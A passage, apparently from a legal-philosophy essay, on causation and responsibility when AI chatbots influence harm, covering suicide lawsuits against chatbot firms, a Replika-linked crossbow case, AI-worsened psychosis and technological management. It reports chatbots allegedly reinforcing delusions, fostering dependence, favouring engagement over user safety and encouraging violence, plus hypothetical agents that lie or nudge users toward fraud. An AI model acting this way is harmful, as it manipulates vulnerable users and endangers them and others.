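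A California appeals court set a stricter test in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who negligently causes a mental illness can be liable for the victim's suicide if the illness produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit it. But if the victim understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, the victim's choice breaks the chain of causation. Defendants who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable even without an uncontrollable impulse, if their conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide.

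Foreseeability was the issue in *R v Wallace* (2018). The defendant had thrown acid over her former partner, leaving him severely disabled and in constant pain. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he died by euthanasia at his own request in Belgium, where it is lawful. The Court of Appeal treated the death as a suicide and said the jury should decide whether it had been reasonably foreseeable, at the time of the attack, that he would kill himself because of his injuries. The jury acquitted her of murder but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the attack clearly caused the death, because the victim had clung to life while he had any hope of recovery.

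Finally, some defendants have a duty to prevent the act that would otherwise break the chain of causation. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, and the courts accepted that he was of sound mind. The House of Lords still held the police liable, because a duty to prevent his suicide would have been meaningless if the suicide itself removed their liability. It halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death, so his self-governance reduced what the police had to pay without clearing them of liability.

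The law limits the duty to prevent another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised.

### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations

Several bereaved families in the United States have asked courts to hold chatbot companies liable. Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, the newspaper Dawn reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. At that stage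 a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

The settlement will not do so either. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

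Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from people close to him. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in San Francisco's superior court, includes claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

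OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI's defence also cites "misuse" of the product.

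These points concern different stages of causation. His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on whether he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. The claim of misuse is closer to the argument that his own choice broke the chain of causation. The more OpenAI emphasises how ill he already was, the harder it is to present his death as a free decision. *Kennedy* does not bind a Californian court, but its reasoning would give OpenAI little support, because he was young and vulnerable.

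His parents face a similar difficulty. To satisfy *Tate* on their negligence claims, they would want to show that he could not control the impulse and that OpenAI's negligence had produced it. Evidence of a long history of suicidal thoughts supports the first point but weakens the second. Proof that the company's systems detected the danger would help to show that his death was foreseeable. OpenAI could cite *Nally* to argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide, but the parents have a good answer. *Nally* concerned a church's counsellors rather than a manufactured product, and a manufacturer has a duty to design a safe product whether or not it is also a therapist.

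It is uncertain whether that answer will work for software. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually regarded software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict product liability applies. According to the article, the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

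More suits have followed. In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose daughter Alice killed herself in July 2025 alleges that OpenAI knowingly designed ChatGPT to keep Alice engaged at the expense of her safety, and that her family had no idea how badly she was suffering.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, so his case raises the issue of choice twice. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the allegation that conversations with ChatGPT had fed his delusions in the preceding weeks. In a claim over his own death, he is the victim whose act might break the chain of causation. He is a third party in a claim over his mother's death, and a deliberate killing by a third party would normally break the chain. The exception for people who are not fully responsible could apply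 to both acts if the delusions were severe enough. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the suit on behalf of his estate because, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), parallel proceedings in a state court would not resolve all the claims. The judge did not decide what caused either death.

### Whether a machine's output can break the chain

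In case 3, the machine comes between a person and the harm. If the supplier sued over the discount, the firm might argue that it could not have predicted that its purchasing agent would lie about being a charity, and that the agent's behaviour broke the chain of causation.

The UKJT gives this argument little support in its statement on AI harms. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the UKJT accepted in its January draft that courts could treat a system's learning of new behaviour as an intervening act that breaks the causal link between developers and what the system eventually does. But it expected courts to be slow to do so, since policy favours finding a legal person liable. The final statement is firmer. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer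 would very probably be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

The taskforce compares autonomous systems to children. Mandagere explains that a child's limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation, even if the child acts deliberately. Someone who gives a six-year-old a box of matches cannot blame the child for the fire. Misuse by a competent adult is different. In a taskforce example described by Freshfields, a knife manufacturer is generally not liable when a criminal stabs somebody, even though it knows that some buyers may be violent.

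Hart and Honoré's account gives a reason to treat the criminal and the machine differently. They gave deliberate acts a special status because people understand themselves as separate individuals through what they do. The purchasing agent has machine autonomy, but its sense of itself is not at stake when a court attributes its lie to the firm. So only a self-governing agent's act should break the causal chain *as a choice*. A machine's output could still break the chain if it were abnormal, as a freak storm can.

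A person's choice can break the chain of causation even if everybody expected it, and Kennedy must have expected Bosque to use the syringe. To break it, a machine's output would have to be unforeseeable, and it is not enough that nobody foresaw the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the workers' employer was liable. Similarly, a firm that lets software negotiate on its behalf can foresee that it may make false statements without foreseeing a particular one. Developers who know that their system behaves unpredictably will find it especially hard to use that unpredictability as a defence.

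The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the taskforce's draft, gives another reason to think that machines never break the chain of causation. If a system's learning broke the chain, injured people would have nobody to claim against. That would be a serious problem for them, but it cannot by itself show that machines never break the chain, because storms sometimes do, even though injured people cannot claim against a storm.

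The argument from self-governance would also no longer apply to a machine that could recognise reasons and act on them as well as an adult can. Being a machine would no longer explain why its choices should not count as intervening acts. A court might still refuse to count them so that victims are not left without compensation. Legislators can avoid the question, as California's did when they barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

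## Choices influenced by systems, and when influence excuses

If the law treats the insurance fraud in case 1 as the user's own free choice, the user has to answer for it alone. That seems fair if the chat assistant merely gave bad advice, but much less fair if it left the user unable to see why the claim was wrong. Both count as influence, so whether it is fair to hold the user solely responsible depends largely on how much the assistant impaired the user's ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

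### Six kinds of influence

The assistant may have only argued, for instance that the user's rent was due, that the insurer would hardly notice the money and that people who make small claims seldom get caught. This is rational persuasion, which means giving someone reasons they can weigh and reject. It relies on the person's ability to respond to reasons and leaves that ability intact. A user who gives in to bad arguments has judged badly, like someone who takes a friend's bad advice.

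A nudge changes how options look without removing any of them or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term. The assistant might have nudged the user by filling in the claim form, so that the user only had to press "send". Nudges work best on people who aren't paying much attention, so a nudge better explains an unnoticed error on page three than an invented theft.

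Deceived people can still respond to reasons, but the reasons they have been given are false. If the assistant had convinced the user that thieves had emptied the garage, the user would have sent the same claim in good faith. We don't usually blame people for what they did not know, unless they should have checked. But in case 1 the user knew there had been no theft.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. On Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards, for example by making them more frightened than the situation justifies. An assistant that kept bringing up eviction might have this effect without making any false statements. A panicking user can still see that fraud is wrong but may give this too little weight, so manipulation weakens the ability to weigh reasons by degrees. Some philosophers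 doubt that software without intentions can manipulate anyone. Their objection matters if we want to blame the software, but it doesn't change the user's panic.

Dependence develops more slowly. Someone who consults an assistant about every message and purchase may get out of practice at making decisions. Ruth let her elders decide nearly everything, but she still knew the money in the till was not hers. Dependence would excuse the user in case 1 only if they could no longer compare the assistant's advice with their own view of right and wrong.

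A coerced person, by contrast, may be reasoning very well. A bank clerk who opens the safe to protect her child is excused because she lacks a fair opportunity to act lawfully. If a blackmailer used the assistant to threaten to release the user's intimate photographs, any excuse the user had would have the same basis.

### Pereboom's four stories

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. In each of his four stories, Professor Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons, and earlier causes guarantee that he will. Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, he would have spared White if he had had certain other reasons, and he is not acting on an irresistible urge. The stories differ in what makes him reason so selfishly:

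- Button: neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which strengthens his selfish reasoning enough to guarantee the murder.
- Program: neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly most of the time.
- Upbringing: his family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way.
- Ordinary life: nobody manipulates him, but past events and the laws of nature lead him to reason this way.

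The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible for the murder in the button story.
2. Between each story and the next, nothing changes that could make him responsible.
3. So Plum is not responsible in the ordinary story either.
4. In that story he meets all the compatibilists' conditions, so those conditions are not enough for responsibility.

Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. He does not object to criticising people to protect others or to help the wrongdoer improve.

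In an essay for the IEET, a think tank concerned with new technology, John Danaher accepts that some manipulation removes freedom. He imagines a brain implant that controls your movements while convincing you that you are making the decisions. He thinks the comparison between manipulation and determinism is the step that needs defending.

Michael McKenna calls a reply "soft-line" if it rejects this comparison. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a soft-line reply to the button story, arguing that Plum does not even act intentionally when someone interferes directly with his brain. If so, Plum resembles the man in Danaher's example, and we can learn nothing from the story about people whose decisions have ordinary causes.

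In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou criticised an earlier version of the story, in which the neuroscientists could control Plum's thoughts from moment to moment. The objection is roughly that either they control so much that the murder is no longer Plum's act, or they control so little that it is unclear why he should escape blame. Pereboom responded by having them press the button just once, to strengthen a selfish tendency Plum already had. This makes it easier to believe that Plum is still an agent, because hunger or bad news can also make people more selfish for a while. But it makes the first premise less convincing, because we don't excuse people for murder when hunger or bad news has made them more selfish.

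Another soft-line reply is that Plum lacks guidance control, which requires that a person's way of reasoning be their own. Pereboom answers that Plum's reasoning seems to be as much his own in the button story as in the program story, or at least enough so for compatibilists like Fischer. A critic could also say that Plum isn't responsible because other people used him for their own purposes. To test this, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance, and he thinks Plum still isn't responsible. If he is right, the responsibility of the user in case 1 doesn't depend on whether anyone at the developer wanted the assistant to encourage fraud.

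McKenna himself prefers a "hard-line" reply, which accepts the comparison but reasons from the ordinary story to the button story. Philosophers disagree about whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary story. If nothing relevant differs between the stories, it should be equally open whether he is responsible in the button story, where he still understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons. Pereboom answers that we should start out undecided about the ordinary story but be willing to learn from the others. He thinks that people usually overlook the causes of a decision and that the neuroscientists make them easy to see.

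This answer explains why the stories are useful but does not show that McKenna is wrong, because someone who sees all the causes clearly may still think Plum deserves blame.

None of these positions gives the user in case 1 a special excuse. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, the user does not deserve blame, but neither does someone who thought of the same fraud alone. A hard-line compatibilist will hold the user responsible as long as the user could still respond to reasons. On a soft-line view, the user would need to show that the assistant did something comparable to pressing the button, and a conversation that the user read, answered and could leave at any time is not very similar. A child who grew up asking an assistant what to value would be closer to Plum in the program story, so a soft-line compatibilist would have more reason to worry about that case.

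### The effect of surroundings

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that people's capacity for responsible action varies with the situation, which partly determines how well they can recognise moral considerations and act on them. Philosophers who hold such views often cite a 1973 study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, who sent 40 theology students one by one past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

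Vargas calls the surroundings that support or weaken responsible agency the "moral ecology." He thinks praise and blame are justified because they tend to make people better at responding to moral considerations. It would be odd to rely on blame alone and ignore surroundings that make people worse at this. On his view, then, some attention should go to whoever designs the surroundings, including the developer of an assistant that agrees with almost everything its users write.

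The difficulty is deciding how much of the situation to count. If we include everything, down to the user's mood when pressing "send", we may conclude that nobody could ever have done better. Vargas answers that the purpose of praise and blame should determine how finely we describe the circumstances. Being alone at night with an encouraging assistant might then count in the user's favour. But the user also had several days between those evenings to think it over, so Vargas's view probably supports somewhat less blame rather than a full excuse.

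### Evidence about persuasion and dependence

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with statements about political issues, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

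A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had one of the largest effects, moving opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average. Telling them to provide facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI can outdo human experts at this kind of persuasion.

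Participants who changed their minds in response to evidence were using their ability to respond to reasons. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which raises a concern about deception. Some participants may have reasoned well from false information. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, so their results do not show that anyone became less able to recognise a good counterargument.

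Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues published an experiment in 2024 that is closer to case 1, because it measured dishonest behaviour. Participants read advice before a task in which they could lie to earn more money. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, whether a language model or a human had written it, and telling participants where it came from made no difference. The people who lied presumably knew they were lying. Few people would excuse them if a friend had suggested it, so it is hard to see why a machine's suggestion should excuse them.

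In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from a single week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs about reality, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal actions to the assistant. They used one of Anthropic's models to rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of the human ones.

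Serious cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

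Some users who sent messages that Claude wrote for them later expressed regret in phrases like "it wasn't me". A defendant might want to say the same. But the researchers also give the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who can say that had a view of their own and thinks they could have followed it. Sharma and colleagues say their definition of disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities", so a person can send a message that does not reflect their values even though they were able to write one that did.

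The study is also limited as evidence about wrongdoers. The researchers filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they did not think an assistant should help such users achieve their aims. That filter might well have removed the conversation in case 1.

Psychiatry offers more direct evidence of lost capacity. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study of patient records from one large American medical centre. "AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that chatbot use seems to trigger or worsen. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the same study, reports that the researchers judged chatbots to have worsened symptoms in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients. The chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas that 18 of them already had, and it seemed to have triggered symptoms in only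 three, who had none before. Doctors do not always ask about chatbots, so the records probably miss some cases. About 61% of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, so many people at risk may not know it.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He recovered after a hospital stay and was well and working full-time seven months later. Bipolar disorder often begins at about his age, so he might have become ill anyway, but the case weakens the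 assumption that only people with a known illness are at risk.

### Influence as a defence

In criminal law, someone may have a defence if a system distorted their picture of the facts, but usually not if it distorted their values. For fraud, English courts ask what the defendant actually believed about the facts and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. If the assistant had persuaded the user that the policy also covered financial hardship, and that "theft" was just the insurer's label for such claims, a jury might acquit. If it had instead persuaded the user that cheating a rich insurer is moral, the jury would have to ignore that opinion.

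The defence of duress does not excuse people merely because they are easy to influence. In *R v Bowen* (1996), a man had obtained electrical goods on credit by deception. He said that two men had threatened to attack him and his family with petrol bombs if he refused. He had a low IQ, and a psychologist described him as unusually suggestible. The Court of Appeal held that his low IQ and suggestibility were irrelevant, because a jury must ask how a person of reasonable firmness would have responded to the threat. Since the law makes no allowance for suggestibility even when someone is threatened with violence, it is very unlikely to make one for someone who gives in to a persistent chatbot.

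Diminished responsibility comes closer to recognising degrees of self-governance. It applies if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand their conduct, form a rational judgement or control themselves, and this helps explain what they did. But in England it is a defence only to murder, which it reduces to manslaughter. Someone who killed because of delusions that a chatbot had encouraged could try to rely on it, but someone who committed fraud because of the same delusions could not.

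American law sometimes acquits people who were talked into a crime, under a defence called entrapment. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending letters to a man under the names of invented organisations before he ordered child pornography from them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents approached him. The defence applies only to persuasion by the state, so Jacobson could not have used it if a private company's automated assistant had sent the same letters, even though the effect on him would have been the same. The rule restrains the police and does not depend on how well the defendant could govern himself.

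### Chatbots in criminal cases

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm her, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describe his long exchanges with Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot replied that this would be all right. By then he believed that he could communicate through it with an angel and that he and the angel would be together after death.

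Three psychiatrists gave evidence. The two who had been in charge of Chail's care in hospital thought he had been psychotic. One added that his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement, and the other said that mental disorder had critically impaired his judgement and self-control. The prosecution's expert accepted that the chatbot might have reinforced Chail's intentions, but did not think he was psychotic or any less to blame.

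Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day but that his responsibility was "still significant", in part because he had formed the plan early in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the Queen. He bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard reduced the sentence for each offence by about a sixth because of mental disorder, before allowing for the guilty pleas. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The total sentence was nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

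The chatbot also helped end the plan. Earlier in December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live, and he gave himself up after remembering this in the castle grounds. So he could still act on a good reason while psychotic, though the reason came from his delusional relationship with the app. Anyone who blames the chatbot for the attack should presumably also give it some credit for the surrender.

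In October 2025 a judge in Maine reached a different result in the case of Samuel Whittemore, who had killed his wife with a fire poker and badly injured his mother. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reports that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. A state psychologist testified that he had bipolar disorder and was in a manic episode, which his use of AI and stress at work had helped to bring on. The judge found him not criminally responsible and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. His use of ChatGPT helps to explain how he became ill, but the verdict depended on his condition at the time of the killing, so he would have had the same defence if sleepless nights at work had brought on the delusions.

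A prosecutor could try to answer such a defence with tracing, arguing that the defendant chose to spend all those hours with a chatbot. This would be unfair to Whittemore, who had no earlier diagnosis and little reason to expect a psychotic episode. It would be more reasonable for someone who had already become delusional in this way and went back to chatbots after their doctors had told them to stay away. But the special rules about self-induced incapacity concern drink and drugs, and it is doubtful that courts should extend them to conversation.

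A delusion *about* AI does not show that AI caused it. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, examined 29 decisions by Quebec courts and tribunals about people with such delusions. They found violence towards others in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central to the delusion and in 8 of the 14 where it was not. This difference could easily be due to chance. They recommend paying more attention to whether patients understand that they are ill and accept treatment.

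Encouragement from a chatbot has done less to excuse people without serious mental illness. Brett Dadig stalked women he met at gyms and threatened them online. According to Court Watch, prosecutors alleged that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. The US Department of Justice says his indictment described how he relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking his victims. Prosecutors included this in their account of his crimes, and he pleaded guilty to 11 counts.

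Courts may also have to decide whether a defendant can stand trial. Daily Journal describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a woman who says GPT-4o fuelled her former partner's violent breakdown. Police arrested him in January 2026 for offences including bomb threats, and he was later found incompetent to stand trial. That finding concerns his ability to understand and take part in the proceedings, so it does not settle whether he was responsible when he made the threats.

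The user in case 1 would almost certainly be guilty of fraud in England, since they knew the claim was false and nobody threatened them. English sentencing guidelines treat fraudsters as less culpable if they became involved through "coercion, intimidation or exploitation". The user could argue that the assistant exploited their money troubles, but the user was the one who stood to gain, and a judge may be reluctant to find exploitation without a person who did the exploiting. The judge would still have a good reason to pass a lighter sentence if the transcripts showed that the user had twice decided against the claim and that the assistant had brought up the rent again each time.

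## Systems that remove the option of disobeying

The user in case 1 could have ignored the chat assistant and closed the claim form. Other systems remove the option of disobeying. Nobody has to persuade or threaten a driver to obey the speed limit if the car cannot exceed it, and a clerk whose payment software blocks unlawful transfers cannot make one even if she wants to.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this technological management. *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) quotes a definition on which the term usually means designing products or places, or automating processes, to exclude either actions that rules alone would otherwise govern or people who would otherwise take part. For example, a speed limiter excludes speeding, and a driverless taxi excludes the driver.

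In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), Brownsword explains that legal rules concern what people *ought* to do, whereas the strictest technological measures concern only what they *can* do. In December 2018, for example, the sighting of a drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days. The British government responded with a rule that extended the no-fly zone for drones to three miles around airports. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. A drone owner can choose to break the new rule and take the consequences, but cannot make that choice if the drone will not take off.

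### The capacities that rules require

A government that relies on law to slow traffic has to publish a limit, announce penalties and catch some of the people who exceed it. Lucy argues that this only makes sense if drivers can understand rules, control their conduct and deliberate about what to do. He says it would be silly to command the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, because they can neither understand the command nor act on it. These capacities resemble reasons-responsiveness but are less demanding, because they do not include a grasp of moral reasons. A speed limiter doesn't depend on any of these capacities, so it works equally well on a driver who cannot read road signs.

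Lucy is concerned about agency, which he defines as being aware of the world, deliberating about it and having some control over how one acts in it. He distinguishes this from autonomy, which also involves evaluating one's own desires. Someone who acts on every impulse can be an agent without being autonomous.

Lucy imagines replacing large parts of private law with technology overnight to test whether agency would survive technological management. Computer programs carry out contracts automatically, so nobody decides whether to keep to one. Electronic boundaries keep people off land they have no right to enter. Infallible self-driving cars and AI surgeons make negligence claims unnecessary, and a digital register settles who owns what. If nothing else changed, this society would seem to contain less agency than ours. Lucy is trying to draw attention to this loss, which is easy to miss when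 each device on its own looks like a harmless improvement.

Lucy considers the objection that people freed from these mundane decisions might use their agency for something better, but he thinks this unlikely, given how little respect technology companies have shown for their users' agency so far. He also considers the objection that the machines might gain whatever agency people lost. He accepts that machines could be agents in his undemanding sense, but argues that this would not make up for the loss, because people matter for their own sake, while tools matter only for their usefulness.

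The third objection is that nobody can count agency, so it makes no sense to say there would be less of it. Lucy answers with the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter's method for measuring freedom, which counts the kinds of action open to a person. Suppose Ann can walk down the street, take a glass of orange juice from a neighbour's premises and walk away. Ben can do all of this except take the juice, because an electronic boundary keeps him out. Ann has one more opportunity for agency than Ben.

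The example is awkward, because Ann's extra opportunity seems to be an opportunity to steal. Lucy acknowledges in his conclusion that the problem is general, since much of the agency that technological management removes consists of chances to break the law. He says we would regret losing those chances only if agency had value even when people use it badly, but he does not argue that it does.

Lucy's method of counting agency may even favour some of these devices. When a speeding driver kills a pedestrian, the pedestrian loses every later opportunity to act. If speed limiters took one kind of action away from each driver and saved hundreds of lives, the total amount of agency might well rise. His argument is more convincing against replacing law wholesale than against any single device.

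### Perfect compliance as a false ideal

The legal theorist Klaus Günther (2026) gives a different reason for preserving the chance to disobey. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, he compares a speed limiter that drivers cannot switch off with a speed bump. The limiter replaces their decision altogether, whereas they still have to react to the bump and can take it too fast if they are willing to damage their cars.

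Günther argues that following a norm involves understanding it and deciding to comply, which requires the "actual freedom" to do otherwise. People hold one another responsible because they credit one another with these abilities. If AI told everyone exactly what to do and made sure they did it, they would no longer need to use their own judgment or motivate themselves, and Günther fears that they would gradually lose the ability to do so. They might also become worse at criticising the rules. He therefore suspects that perfect compliance is a false ideal, even for good laws, though he does not think that anyone has a right to break the speed limit.

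He concedes that it would be hard to argue in public against a chip that keeps cars to the speed limit or stops drunk drivers from starting them. His concern is how far such measures should go. His warning about moral judgement is also an empirical prediction, but he supports it by citing other legal scholars rather than studies of how people behave. Trains have long kept their doors locked between stations, and this seems unlikely to have made passengers less responsible.

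Günther's concern about criticism is more persuasive. Suppose a government bans donations to a peaceful protest movement. If the banks' software blocks every donation, nobody can break the ban openly and then challenge it as a defendant in court. Opponents can still campaign and vote, but they lose one way of showing that a law is unjust.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas explains why the law should leave people room to decide. The paper is mainly about AI judges and mentions technological management only briefly, with the example of a system that disables someone's car after a missed payment. In his view, the rule of law chiefly serves rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the resulting judgement. People can take laws into account in this reasoning when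 the laws are clear and stable. A borrower who receives a court summons can pay, negotiate or dispute the debt. If a system disables her car instead, she may still have good reasons for not paying, but they don't affect whether she can drive to work.

### The case for removing the option

Fences and locks are old forms of technological management. A guard rail on a mountain road protects drivers without relying on their good judgement, and few people would want to remove it for that reason. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword believes that human dignity lies in freely choosing to do the right thing, but he admits that there is no reason to think locks and safes have destroyed the conditions for moral life. Even with much more technological management, people might have plenty of other occasions to do right, or to refuse to obey a rule that offends their conscience.

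Victims have even more at stake. Parents whose child was killed by a speeding driver would hardly accept that he needed the option of speeding so that he could choose to slow down. He had no right to that option, as Günther agrees, and punishing him does not bring back the child. If a speed limiter would have prevented the death with little burden on anyone else, it is hard to see what drivers would lose that could outweigh saving the child's life.

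Brownsword replies that a lock is usually one person's private precaution, whereas a state could use technology to control behaviour in a concerted way. Each step might be small, but the steps can gradually add up to too much control. He leaves it to each community to decide where the limit lies.

One way to decide whether a system should remove the option of disobeying a rule is to ask what the rule protects. Brownsword distinguishes people who want free moral choice in every area of life from people who would accept technological control where it protects conditions that everyone needs, such as physical safety. Speed limiters are among the easiest controls to defend on the second view, because speed limits protect life. Software that enforced rules about whom people may support or what they may read would be much harder to defend.

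Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, consider software that generates a personal rule for each individual, and they judge its uses by asking which decisions people ought to make for themselves. They see no necessary objection to replacing the alcohol limit for drivers with software that assesses from someone's driving whether they are impaired. But they object to using a dead person's online behaviour to work out who should get her property. Even if software could identify her preferences more accurately than a will, the law of wills exists to let her decide. This distinction seems right, since she could reasonably have left her money to any of several people, whereas a driver passing a school has no comparable need to choose between 20 and 40 miles an hour.

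### When the speed limiter fails

Suppose a limiter is meant to hold cars to 20 miles an hour outside a school, but a fault lets one car reach 35, and the car hits a child. If the driver was pressing the accelerator and could have slowed down, the fault restored his option of disobeying, and he is responsible for how he used it. In England he could be guilty of speeding even if he did not notice he was doing it. If the fault had instead made the car accelerate and disabled the brakes, he would have had no control over its speed.

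A civil court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have noticed that the car was going too fast. Today the answer would probably be yes. After decades of reliable limiters, though, careful drivers might rarely look at the speedometer, so this driver's failure to look might no longer be negligent.

The child would probably also have a claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, because the limiter is part of a physical product. The manufacturer might argue that the driver caused the accident by choosing to speed, but that argument would be weak if the limiter was there to stop drivers from speeding. The police in *Reeves* had a similar difficulty when they relied in their defence on a prisoner's suicide, which they had a duty to prevent. A court could still make the driver bear part of the loss.

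Tasioulas distinguishes between answering for the design or adoption of an automated system and answering for a particular decision. He is writing about AI judges, but the distinction also applies to the speed limiter. Its engineers can explain how they tested it, but none of them decided that this car should pass this school at 35 miles an hour. This need not affect the child's compensation, but it may matter to parents who want someone to account for what happened that afternoon, and the driver may be the only person who can.

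### Emergencies

A limiter can also do harm by working properly. If a father were driving his badly bleeding daughter to hospital along an empty road at night, the limiter would stop him from speeding. Without it, he could speed and defend himself later. English law has a defence called duress of circumstances for people who reasonably break certain laws, including driving laws, to avoid death or serious injury. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said that his wife had threatened to kill herself unless he drove her son to work. The Court of Appeal held that he should have had the chance to put this defence to a jury.

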